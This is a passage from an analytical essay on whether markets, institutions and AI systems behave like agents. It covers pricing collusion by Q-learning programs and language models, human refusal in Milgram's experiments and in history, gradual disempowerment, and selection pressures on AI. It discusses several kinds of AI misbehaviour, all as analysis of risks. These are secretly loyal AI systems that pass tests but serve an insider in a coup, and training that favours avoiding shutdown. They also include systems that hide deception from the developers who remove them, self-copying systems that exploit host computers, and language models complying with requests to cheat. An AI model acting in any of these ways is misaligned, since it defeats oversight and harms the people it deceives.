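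The market shows goal-like behaviour, though its parts have no goals beyond avoiding a loss. If the buyers' values change, the goods go to different buyers. But each program follows one fixed rule, so under the assumptions of Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem about fixed policies, the 12 programs together do not form a non-trivial agent.

### Does a market have a goal?

A market of people might still act like an agent, and one theorem appears to identify its goal. The economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, under strict conditions, a market in equilibrium maximises

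$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is what person $i$ ends up with, $u_i$ is the utility that person gets from it, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. Everyone must take prices as given, extra amounts of a good must not become more valuable the more one has, and everything people care about must have a price, so pollution that nobody pays for rules the result out.

This sum isn't much of a goal because of how its weights are set. A person's weight is larger when an extra pound would add less to their utility, so the rich usually count for more. If everyone's utility from two goods is $\ln x + \ln y$, someone with three times as much wealth has three times the weight. A tax that moved wealth from one person to another would change the sum that the market maximises. One generally has to find the equilibrium to learn the weights, so the formula is better at describing the outcome than predicting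 it. The market does produce a rate for trading off one person's utility against another's, which Drexler's services lack, but only as a by-product of who owns what.

Even two shoppers can together make purchases that no single rational shopper would make. Suppose Anna and Ben each have £10 a week to spend in a café. Anna wants five coffees before she will spend anything on tea, and Ben wants five teas before he will spend anything on coffee.

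| | Tea £1, coffee £2 | Tea £2, coffee £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 teas, 5 coffees | 2 teas, 6 coffees |
| Ben | 6 teas, 2 coffees | 5 teas, 0 coffees |
| Together | 6 teas, 7 coffees | 7 teas, 6 coffees |

Anna's choices are consistent, because she couldn't have afforded two teas and six coffees at the first set of prices. Ben's are consistent for the same reason. Together, though, they spend £20 on six teas and seven coffees when seven teas and six coffees would have cost only £19. When the prices swap, they buy seven teas and six coffees for £20, although their previous order would now cost £19. A single shopper who made both of these choices would prefer each order to the other.

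In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result. Even if every consumer is perfectly rational, total demand in a market has to meet only three weak conditions. It changes smoothly with prices, it stays the same if all prices double, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they have to sell. Apart from some technicalities about prices close to zero, any pattern of demand that meets these conditions could come from some group of rational consumers, so total demand need not be consistent in the way each consumer's demand is.

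Economists often model a whole economy as one "representative" consumer. Alan Kirman argued against this practice in 1992. A representative consumer that fits past data may respond to a new policy differently from the people it stands for. It can even prefer one situation to another when every actual person prefers the second. A market does behave like one person under some conditions, for example if everyone has the same tastes and spends each extra pound in the same way. But economists have to show that such conditions hold in the market they are modelling.

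Changing the rules tests this more directly. Suppose the authorities forbid the six traders in the earlier example from charging more than £3. Only the £2 seller can still afford to sell, and any of the three buyers might get the item, so the total gain is £8, £6 or £1 instead of £12. An agent that wanted the £12 would look for a way round the limit, but the random traders would keep drawing numbers. Human traders might get round it, for instance by adding a large delivery charge, but each pair would do this for its own benefit rather than to restore the total.

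*A market is a neural network*, an essay on an internet forum, also concludes that markets are not agents, though they contain firms that look like agents. It compares the way money flows from consumers back through firms to their suppliers with the way training adjusts an AI model layer by layer. The main risk it describes is that this process arrives at whatever people find hardest to stop buying, whether or not it is good for them. That would be a drift in Drexler's sense.

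### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Some groups of sellers within a market look more like a single agent than the market does. A cartel, for instance, sets prices for the joint benefit of its members. Until recently, economists assumed that forming a cartel required people who understood what they were doing. The idea that independent pricing programs could learn to keep prices high dates to about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

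Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave the first widely influential demonstration in 2020. They had two simulated firms set prices repeatedly, using a simple method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a score $Q(s,a)$ for every price $a$ it could charge in every situation $s$, where the situation is the prices both firms charged recently. After earning a profit $\pi$ and moving to a new situation $s'$, it updates the score to

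$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The programs started by trying prices at random and gradually relied more on their scores. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

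Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This punishment made the first cut unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from undercutting each other.

Yannai Gonczarowski, Sara Fish and Ran Shorrer repeated this kind of experiment with language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they call theirs the first experimental study of whether such models collude on prices without anyone intending it. They told each model to seek long-run profit for its firm and showed it the history of prices and sales. The models settled on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, whereas Q-learning can need hundreds of thousands. Small changes in the instructions' wording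 changed how high the prices went, and the models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about price wars, so the lack of an instruction to collude is less significant for them than for programs that start with random scores.

Later work extends the finding beyond matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models running simulated firms divided a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also reports a 2026 study by Affonso of shopping assistants based on language models. The platform and the sellers each learned to exploit the assistants' biases in complementary ways, which harmed consumers even though the platform and sellers had no agreement.

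This may not happen as easily outside the laboratory. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues argued in 2024 that Q-learning programs may keep prices high by mistake, because they stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. When the programs explored more thoroughly, prices became more competitive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical programs in very simple markets. In its model, high prices are harder to sustain if one firm is less patient than the other.

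The standard theory of cartels explains why. Suppose each firm earns 5 a round while prices are high, 8 in a round when it undercuts its rival, and 2 in every round after that, because the rival retaliates. A firm that values next round's profit at $\delta$ times this round's will keep its price high only if

$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \ge 8 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. If one firm's $\delta$ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4, the second will undercut, however patient the first is.

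Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so the evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that the programs were responding to each other.

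Two programs that restore a high price after a forced cut behave more like an agent than Gode and Sunder's auction does. But two fixed rules could produce the same pattern if one set a low price in response to the other's low price and both then returned to the high price. A better test would be to raise one firm's costs. A single owner of both firms would shift sales to the firm with lower costs, even if that reduced the other firm's profit. Two programs that each seek their own profit have no reason to do so unless they gain from it later.

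The programs are also more like an organisation's employees than like cells, because someone has given each of them the goal of making a profit and they change their prices to make more. The random traders have no such goal, so they are better evidence that order can come from very simple parts. Their market is also further from being an agent, because it would keep matching bids the same way under a rule that left every trader worse off.

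## When do the people inside an institution stop it?

The random traders in Gode and Sunder's auction could decline an offer only if it would lose them money, whereas a clerk or a soldier can refuse an order because she thinks it is wrong. Institutions act through people like her, so she and her colleagues could in principle stop an institution that had drifted into doing harm, whether or not it is an agent.

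### Authority needs consent

Chester Barnard, who ran New Jersey's telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. Newport's *Authority Revisited* explains the older, formal theory, in which authority comes down from the owners, who get it from society through the institution of private property.

Barnard imagined ranking all the orders an employee might receive by how acceptable she finds them. She would certainly refuse some and hesitate over others. Many others fall within what he called her zone of indifference, and she obeys these without asking whether her manager has the right to give them. For example, a clerk may file forms however her manager likes but refuse to forge one. The zone is wider when the job offers her more. Her colleagues widen it too, because most of them benefit from the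 organisation and disapprove of anyone who makes difficulties. Sensible managers rarely give orders outside the zone, so refusals are rare and authority seems to come from the top.

Nearly two decades later, according to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to think that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority. An indifferent clerk obeys an order unless it burdens her too much, and an order that harms only strangers may not burden her at all.

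In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an institution who object can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). If the people who care most about a problem leave first, those who remain complain less. But people who never leave are easy to ignore. Hirschman's example was the officials in President Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War. They voiced their doubts in meetings, but colleagues came to expect this and discounted it, and hardly any of the doubters resigned in protest.

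Members can also withdraw their goodwill without disobeying anyone, as in a work-to-rule protest. In the summer of 1968, American air traffic controllers began keeping aircraft exactly as far apart as the regulations required. They called this Operation Air Safety, and it delayed flights across the country. Airports had handled the traffic only because controllers used their judgement about when to bend the rules.

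### How often people refuse

Managers depend on consent, but people give it very readily. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes a version in which a volunteer thinks he is helping with a study of memory. He tests a man in the next room on pairs of words and gives him what he believes is an electric shock for every mistake, each stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The man is an actor and receives no shocks, but he protests more and more insistently while an experimenter tells the volunteer to go on. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued to 450 volts.

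Milgram's volunteers don't seem to have enjoyed giving the shocks. When he let 40 other volunteers choose the shock level, the strongest shocks they gave averaged 82.5 volts. Another 40 people, who only heard a description of the experiment, all predicted that they themselves would stop before the end.

Milgram then added two more "teachers", both actors. One refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210, and each went to sit elsewhere in the room. Only four of the 40 volunteers went on to the end. Of the 36 who stopped, 27 said they would have done so without the others' example. Many of them must have been wrong, because only 14 of 40 had stopped in the version without peers.

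*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, with 740 volunteers in total. Overall, 43.6% of them gave the maximum shock, but the share varied widely between versions.

| Situation | Volunteers who went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter | 26 of 40 |
| Two peers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Two peers obey | 29 of 40 |
| The volunteer reads the words and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
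| The experimenter leaves the level to the volunteer | 1 of 40 |

The fourth result is the most worrying for organisations, because they divide work so that few members do the harmful part themselves. Each version had only 20 or 40 volunteers, so small differences between versions mean little, but the contrast between four and 26 is too large to put down to chance. Haslam and colleagues mention archival research that found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's public account and what happened in his laboratory.

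The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could not tell themselves, as laboratory volunteers can, that the institution would not let anyone come to harm. German police battalions had about 500 men each, and the ordinary members of the reserve battalions were mostly civilian draftees whom the army considered too old for the front (Browning, 1991). On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish town of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the battalion that it had to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to do it.

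One man, Otto-Julius Schimke, stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain off. Ten or twelve others then turned in their rifles, according to passages from Browning's book quoted in LitCharts' guide to *Ordinary Men*. The rest of the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day, although some men asked to be released after the shooting began.

*Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), an excerpt from his 1992 book, estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Browning considers several explanations, including careerism, indoctrination, deference to authority and conformity, and accepts none without qualification. Fear of punishment explains little of what happened that morning, since the commander, Trapp, had offered to excuse men from the killing. But the men had very little time to think, and anyone who stepped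 forward did so in front of comrades who would have to do his share. The dozen refusals did not stop the massacre, because Trapp had hundreds of other men.

### The Philippine army in 1986

Refusal has sometimes brought down a government. In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines claimed victory in an election that independent monitors believed he had lost. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) describes how he fell. Discontented officers had been planning to attack the presidential palace. When the regime discovered the plot, the officers and the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, barricaded themselves in two military camps, and General Fidel Ramos joined them. The Archbishop of Manila, Jaime Sin, called on the public to protect the rebels. Hundreds of thousands of unarmed people, including nuns and priests, stood between the camps and Marcos's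 tanks. The troops retreated, soldiers mutinied across the country, and on 25 February Marcos fled to Hawaii.

The first officers to rebel were trying to seize power, so conscience doesn't explain the whole mutiny. The crews who would not drive over civilians are a better example of people stopping an institution. Marcos had been able to send the same army against communist guerrillas for years, and Stephan and Chenoweth argue that soldiers change sides more easily when the opposition isn't trying to kill them. Marcos agreed to leave only after the United States had made clear that it would stop supporting him, so the mutiny was not the only cause of his departure.

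Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They report that large-scale defections by the security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, but this figure is an estimate of how much defections multiply the ratio of successes to failures, not the probability of success. Suppose nonviolent campaigns without defections succeeded once for every ten times they failed, or 9% of the time if we ignore partial successes. With defections there would be 4.65 successes for every failure, or 82%, which is nine times the probability. E-IR's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review by David Cortright of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, gives their later estimate that defections raise the probability of success by 60%.

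It is also unclear how much of this is causal, because soldiers may desert a government when they can see it is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data don't record the order of events well enough to establish causes. They found no significant effect of defections on violent campaigns, and about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved no large-scale defections. Defections probably help nonviolent campaigns, but the figure of 46 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

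### One refusal among twenty people

If each member of a group refuses an order with probability $p$, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ members refuses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 20 members each have a 5% chance of refusing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one refuses is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If they think so alike that either all refuse or none do, the chance is only 5%. An institution can therefore be fairly likely to contain an objector even if each member is very obedient, provided the members differ from one another.

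Both groups average one refusal per order, but in the group that thinks alike, either all twenty members refuse or none do. That would help if stopping the institution took ten refusals. The uniform group would produce at least ten on 5% of orders, while twenty independent members would do so only about once in 90 million orders. Differences among members help when one refusal is enough, which is the case only if the member who refuses is hard to replace or can alert people who are able to intervene.

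If a refusal has a 10% chance of stopping the order for one of these reasons, twenty independent members would stop it with probability $1 - 0.995^{20}$, which is 9.5% instead of 64%. The dozen men at Józefów had little chance of stopping anything, since Trapp could replace them on the spot and nobody above him would have objected.

Workers have less power to stop an institution when it can replace them, as US air traffic controllers learned in 1981. About 13,000 of them went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and military controllers kept a reduced service running. The work-to-rule protest of 1968 had been harder to deal with, because nobody could dismiss a controller for following the regulations.

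Real people fall somewhere between the independent group and the uniform one. Milgram's volunteers were far more likely to refuse after seeing others refuse, and at Józefów the others stepped forward only after Trapp had protected Schimke. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the same side as other soldiers, so they back whichever side they expect to win. The first refusal can therefore matter a great deal even if the person refusing is easy to replace, and a government that hides early refusals may prevent later ones.

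### Replacing the people

If institutions depend on people who might refuse, replacing those people with AI could remove a check that nobody designed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, audiences and soldiers, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society that didn't need people.

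They describe two ways the police and the army restrain a government. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand by while others do. Individual members can also refuse particular orders. Automating the forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would let a government break up protests before they grew.

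Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate. Rival states might be doing it, and machines cost less than officials and can run all night. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build their own power bases or defy their superiors out of personal conviction. Officials can do both, which gives a government a reason to replace them but also lets them restrain it.

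In this account, each firm or ministry replaces people because machines do the job better, so people come to matter less to all of them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any institution being an agent. Drexler would call it a tropism. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could protect people from another. For example, if AI did most of the work and governments taxed its profits to support everyone else, people would keep their incomes but depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land, energy and food, because AI systems use these resources more profitably.

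Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing example is the rentier state, which needs little tax from its citizens because it has other income, such as oil revenue. They report that such governments tend to be less responsive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, probably because it was one long before the oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and concluded in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals does not generally make them more authoritarian. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. A government that can do without its citizens' money may ignore them, but established institutions can stop it. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, so they don't show what happens when a government can do without those as well.

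*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. Voters and officials who still have power at the beginning could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that competition between firms and between states makes this hard, because those who hold back lose ground to rivals.

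In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a case in which somebody does intend the result. In a summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, they explain that even dictators rely on other people today, because they need personnel to use military force and civil servants to carry out government policy. A leader with a workforce of AI systems loyal only to him could do without both. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties. An insider at an AI company might train a system to behave normally in every test but serve him when it mattered, and a government might then install it throughout its army. They think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to attempt such a coup.

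This argument requires fewer assumptions than the one about gradual decline. Marcos's tank crews stopped because they could see nuns in front of them. A ruler could remove that check by automating only the units he needed for a few days, even if the rest of society still ran on human work.

### Machines that refuse

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order them to. Such a system might refuse more reliably than people do. Almost two-thirds of Milgram's volunteers obeyed when they were alone with the experimenter, and an AI system need not fear for its career or care what its comrades think. A police force whose machines reliably refused to shoot unarmed people would be less dangerous than Trapp's battalion.

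But somebody has to decide what the machines refuse. If that is the leader the refusals are meant to restrain, they give little protection. He may also be able to retrain a system quickly after it refuses him, which he could not have done with the Philippine army. The law also helps only while it forbids the act, and a government in full control of the legislature can change it. Davidson and colleagues' concern about loyalty is therefore mainly about who controls the training and whether anyone outside can check the result.

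Another reply is that human refusal is not always good. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools, officials in Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed the county's public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than integrate them. Refusal can also block too much. If each of 20 officials independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good order, 64% of good orders will meet at least one refusal, so an institution that any member could stop would get very little done. Refusal should probably be easy where a mistake would be irreversible, such as when soldiers are ordered to shoot, and harder where delay causes the harm.

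Experiments can test whether AI systems refuse as often as people do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Many of the studies used a game in which a person sees a die roll, reports the result, and earns more for reporting a higher number. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them and instructed it by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, without having to ask for a lie, only 12% to 16% chose full honesty.

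In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model to carry out. Both nearly always complied when asked to be honest, but their compliance differed when they were asked to be completely dishonest.

| Task | Human agents who fully complied | AI agents that fully complied |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

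Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. General appeals to ethics did little. An explicit ban on cheating in the specific task worked best, but according to the abstract, even task-specific warnings usually only reduced how often the models complied with requests to cheat.

If an instruction to cheat had to pass through three people who decided independently and complied at the rate people did in the die-roll task, at least one would fail to comply fully 93% of the time. With three independent machines complying at the machines' rate in that task, this would happen 20% of the time. If the machines were identical copies that always decided alike, it would happen 7% of the time.

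The stakes in these games were small, and reporting a false die roll is much less serious than shooting at a crowd. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how their systems handle such requests. The human agents could also refuse more easily than Milgram's volunteers, because they had only a stranger's written instruction and nobody stood over them. So neither the 42% for people nor the 93% for machines is fixed. Still, a person who objects to cheating already has that objection before she receives her instructions. In these experiments a ban affected the models most when someone wrote it into the instructions for that task, and whoever writes the instructions can leave it out.

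## Is AI shaped by the same kind of selection as living things?

Almost everyone wants to stay alive without being taught to, because natural selection favoured ancestors who survived long enough to have children. If AI systems develop through a similar process, they might come to act as if they wanted to survive, even though no developer intended it.

Drexler thinks the processes are too different for this to happen by default, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks they are alike in the ways that matter. They are partly talking about different things. Drexler's argument is mainly about how developers train a model, and Hendrycks's is mainly about which AI systems people keep using and copying.

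| | Organisms | Training a model | Choosing AI systems to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | The model's parameters | Models, instructions and suppliers' designs |
| What later versions inherit | Their parents' genes | Parameters from the previous step | Code, data, parameters and ideas, often from rivals |
| What succeeds | Organisms that leave offspring | Parameters that reduce errors on training tasks | Systems that people buy, keep or imitate |
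| Who selects | Nobody | An algorithm, by a measure that developers chose | Developers, buyers, users and regulators |
| Must a system keep itself going to leave descendants? | Yes, until it reproduces | No | No, but developers may be more likely to copy systems that stay in use |

Training is only loosely a form of selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a network's random starting parameters as the variation, and training as a force that strengthens the useful patterns among them. But nothing produces new variation afterwards, whereas mutation keeps producing it in living things. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) similarly points out that whole models rarely produce offspring by combining their parameters.

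### What training rewards

Drexler sets out his argument in *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026.

1. What a process selects determines what persists.
2. Evolution selects whole organisms. One that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so animals' abilities exist because they helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with something that did.
3. AI development selects parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine its output, as well as designs, training methods and data. It keeps whatever makes models better at their tasks.
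4. Training doesn't measure whether a model persists, and a stored model need not do anything to continue.
5. Training therefore doesn't produce a basic drive to survive by default. It produces systems that apply their intelligence when somebody asks them to.

Most models learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the retailer's forecasting tool multiplies this month's sales by a parameter $w$, which starts at 1. Sales are 100 this month and turn out to be 120 the next, so the squared error is $L = (100w - 120)^2 = 400$. The algorithm then applies the rule

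$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The slope $dL/dw$ is −4,000, so if $\eta$ is 0.00002, $w$ rises to 1.08 and the squared error falls to 144. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether anyone will still use the tool next year. The old version's mistake also determined how the algorithm changed it, whereas a rabbit that a fox catches before it breeds contributes nothing to later rabbits.

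Drexler thinks the breeding of domestic animals is a closer parallel to AI development than evolution in the wild. People bred cattle for milk and docility, and dogs for work and companionship, and many of these traits would be a handicap in the wild. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic species that return to the wild, the abundance of domesticated animals and plants shows how much domestication can benefit a lineage in evolutionary terms.

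The parallel is imperfect, but the difference mostly supports Drexler's argument. Sheep still run from wolves after thousands of years of breeding for docility, because their wild ancestors did and breeders only modified the animals they started with. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so they have no inherited drives of that kind.

### Drexler's exceptions

Some AI systems may still act as if they wanted to survive, and *The Resource Frame* lists several ways this could happen. Drexler attributes such behavior to particular conditions, which people can change, rather than to intelligence itself.

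Language models can imitate human drives because they learn from text by people who want to live, gain power and carry out long-term plans. A model can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. Drexler thinks they are easier to change than an animal's drives. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and says that a model which seems to deceive people only appears to do so, because it has no interests for deception to serve. This distinction may help an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour, but someone who believes the model's false statements is still misled.

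Drexler argues that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This is right if the system can never affect whether the game continues during training. But suppose a robot earns a point for each box it delivers, and someone sometimes switches it off during training. A robot that avoids being switched off will deliver more boxes, so training can favour avoiding it even though the reward is only for deliveries.

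Developers might also build systems that maintain goals over time. Drexler considers firms' pursuit of profit a worse problem. A supplier that charges monthly loses money when a customer cancels, so it has a reason to make its tool hard to remove. The tool then stays in use as if it were trying to, although only the supplier wants that.

### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Firms, armies and individuals will adapt AI systems to different uses, which supplies variation. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers build new systems from old ones, and reuse designs and data that worked even when they train a model from scratch. People also copy some systems more than others.

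Hendrycks also argues that firms and governments that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to those that don't, and that they will adopt whichever systems work best. One firm might tell its AI system never to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will usually do better. He also expects selection to favour systems that appear more useful than they are, are hard to switch off, or gain resources. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

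In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) calls this a question of degree, because the strength of selection depends on the amount of competition and variation. He also accepts in the original paper that people could prevent such selection, though this would require coordination on an unprecedented scale.

His conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because he defines selfishness very broadly. A system is selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. Taking over a task and leaving a person without a job often counts, so the power loom was selfish by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI system that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems. Selection could favour selfish AI in this sense without giving any system a drive to survive.

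In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not anyone does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them just as evolution in the wild does. But the expectation that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, and many breeds became gentle. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems fit this definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. The two philosophers add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could develop AI systems to kill.

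They also doubt that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. But passengers hear about a crash and can choose another airline. A firm that buys an AI system has less reason to avoid one that harms strangers, particularly if nobody can trace the harm.

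Boudry and Friederich argue less convincingly that selection acts less strongly on AI because developers borrow from one another, which mixes lineages. Bacteria also acquire genes from one another, and genes for antibiotic resistance spread faster as a result. A system also doesn't have to reproduce itself to have heredity. The biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that human customs can supply it. For example, parents might have the algorithms from their own AI devices copied to their children's.

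### Many breeders

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment, as in Tierra. They think AI research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers objections to comparing AI development with breeding. One is that no single breeder is in charge of AI. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it, and downstream platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks selectors with different aims are less likely to produce one type of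 AI, just as different breeders produced different dogs.

Many breeders with different aims can produce the same trait if it affects what all of them collect. Wild wheat, barley and rice drop their seeds when ripe, but the cultivated forms hold on to them. Harvesters in different places gathered more of the seeds that had not fallen, then sowed part of the harvest, probably without meaning to change the plants. Darwin called this unconscious selection. Appearing useful could be a trait of this kind in AI, since it makes almost any buyer more likely to choose a system.

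Müller and colleagues also object that people breed animals for traits like fur colour, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, but select AI for intelligence, which may. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they have had little opportunity to be hard to control. A purchasing tool has more opportunity if it can send emails and spend money.

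The Darwin Gödel Machine has been described as a step towards an ecosystem. The system picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version is better at coding. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests, and that these tests largely determine which programs have successors. He seems to be right, and researchers likewise chose the rewards in the artificial-life program Avida.

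Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because they can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will find nothing, but at a million uses a day it will fail about ten times a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders selected dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but he and Friederich had themselves described potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

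Selection by appearance can also favour concealment. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand pulled up the weeds they recognised, and over many generations the barnyard grass that remained came to look like rice. Developers who remove every system they catch deceiving people may similarly be left with those they failed to catch. However, developers who discover a fault can stop copying every version that has it, whereas barnyard grass sows its own seeds. Boudry and Friederich call the worry about hidden selfishness nearly circular, since an AI system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. But imitation or reinforcement learning could make a system selfish in the first place, and selection can produce concealment without any motive, as it did in barnyard grass.

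Developers would lose their advantage if AI systems copied themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which systems did so without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They acknowledge that this ability to self-copy did not result from evolution, but say it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry also wants to ban the release of self-copying systems, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a catastrophe.

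### Which systems stay in use

We can't tell from Drexler's account of training which systems will become common afterwards. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a firm's daily work that removing it is inconvenient. Suppose 1,000 firms use each kind, and every year 30% of the remaining users decide to drop theirs. Everyone who decides to drop the easy kind does so, but half of those trying to drop the entangled kind give up and keep it. After five years, 168 of the easy systems and 444 of the entangled ones would still be in use. The entangled kind's share would have risen from 50% to 73% without either kind trying to survive.

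The makeup of the next generation depends on heredity. If developers design it without regard to which systems are in use, and build equal numbers of each kind, the entangled kind's share returns to 50%. If they copy the systems still in use, in proportion to their numbers, that share starts at 73% and reaches 95% after two more five-year rounds.

Buyers can reverse this only by choosing the easy kind more than 2.64 times as often as the entangled kind, because an entangled system is 2.64 times as likely to last five years. If they choose it only twice as often, the entangled kind's share still grows, even though people made every decision and most of them chose the easy kind.

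Competition between firms can also spread a system that nobody has compared with the alternatives. If retailers with an aggressive advertising tool grow while their rivals close, the tool becomes more common, provided the surviving firms keep it, as Winter's objection to Alchian implies. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's equation to cases like this, with separate terms for selection between firms, among the people inside them and among their AI agents.

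Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment can evolve enough to require controls. In the example with the two kinds of system, regulators would have to measure how much longer the entangled kind lasts, how often developers copy it, and how strongly buyers avoid it.

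## What changes when the parts are fast, copyable and intelligent?

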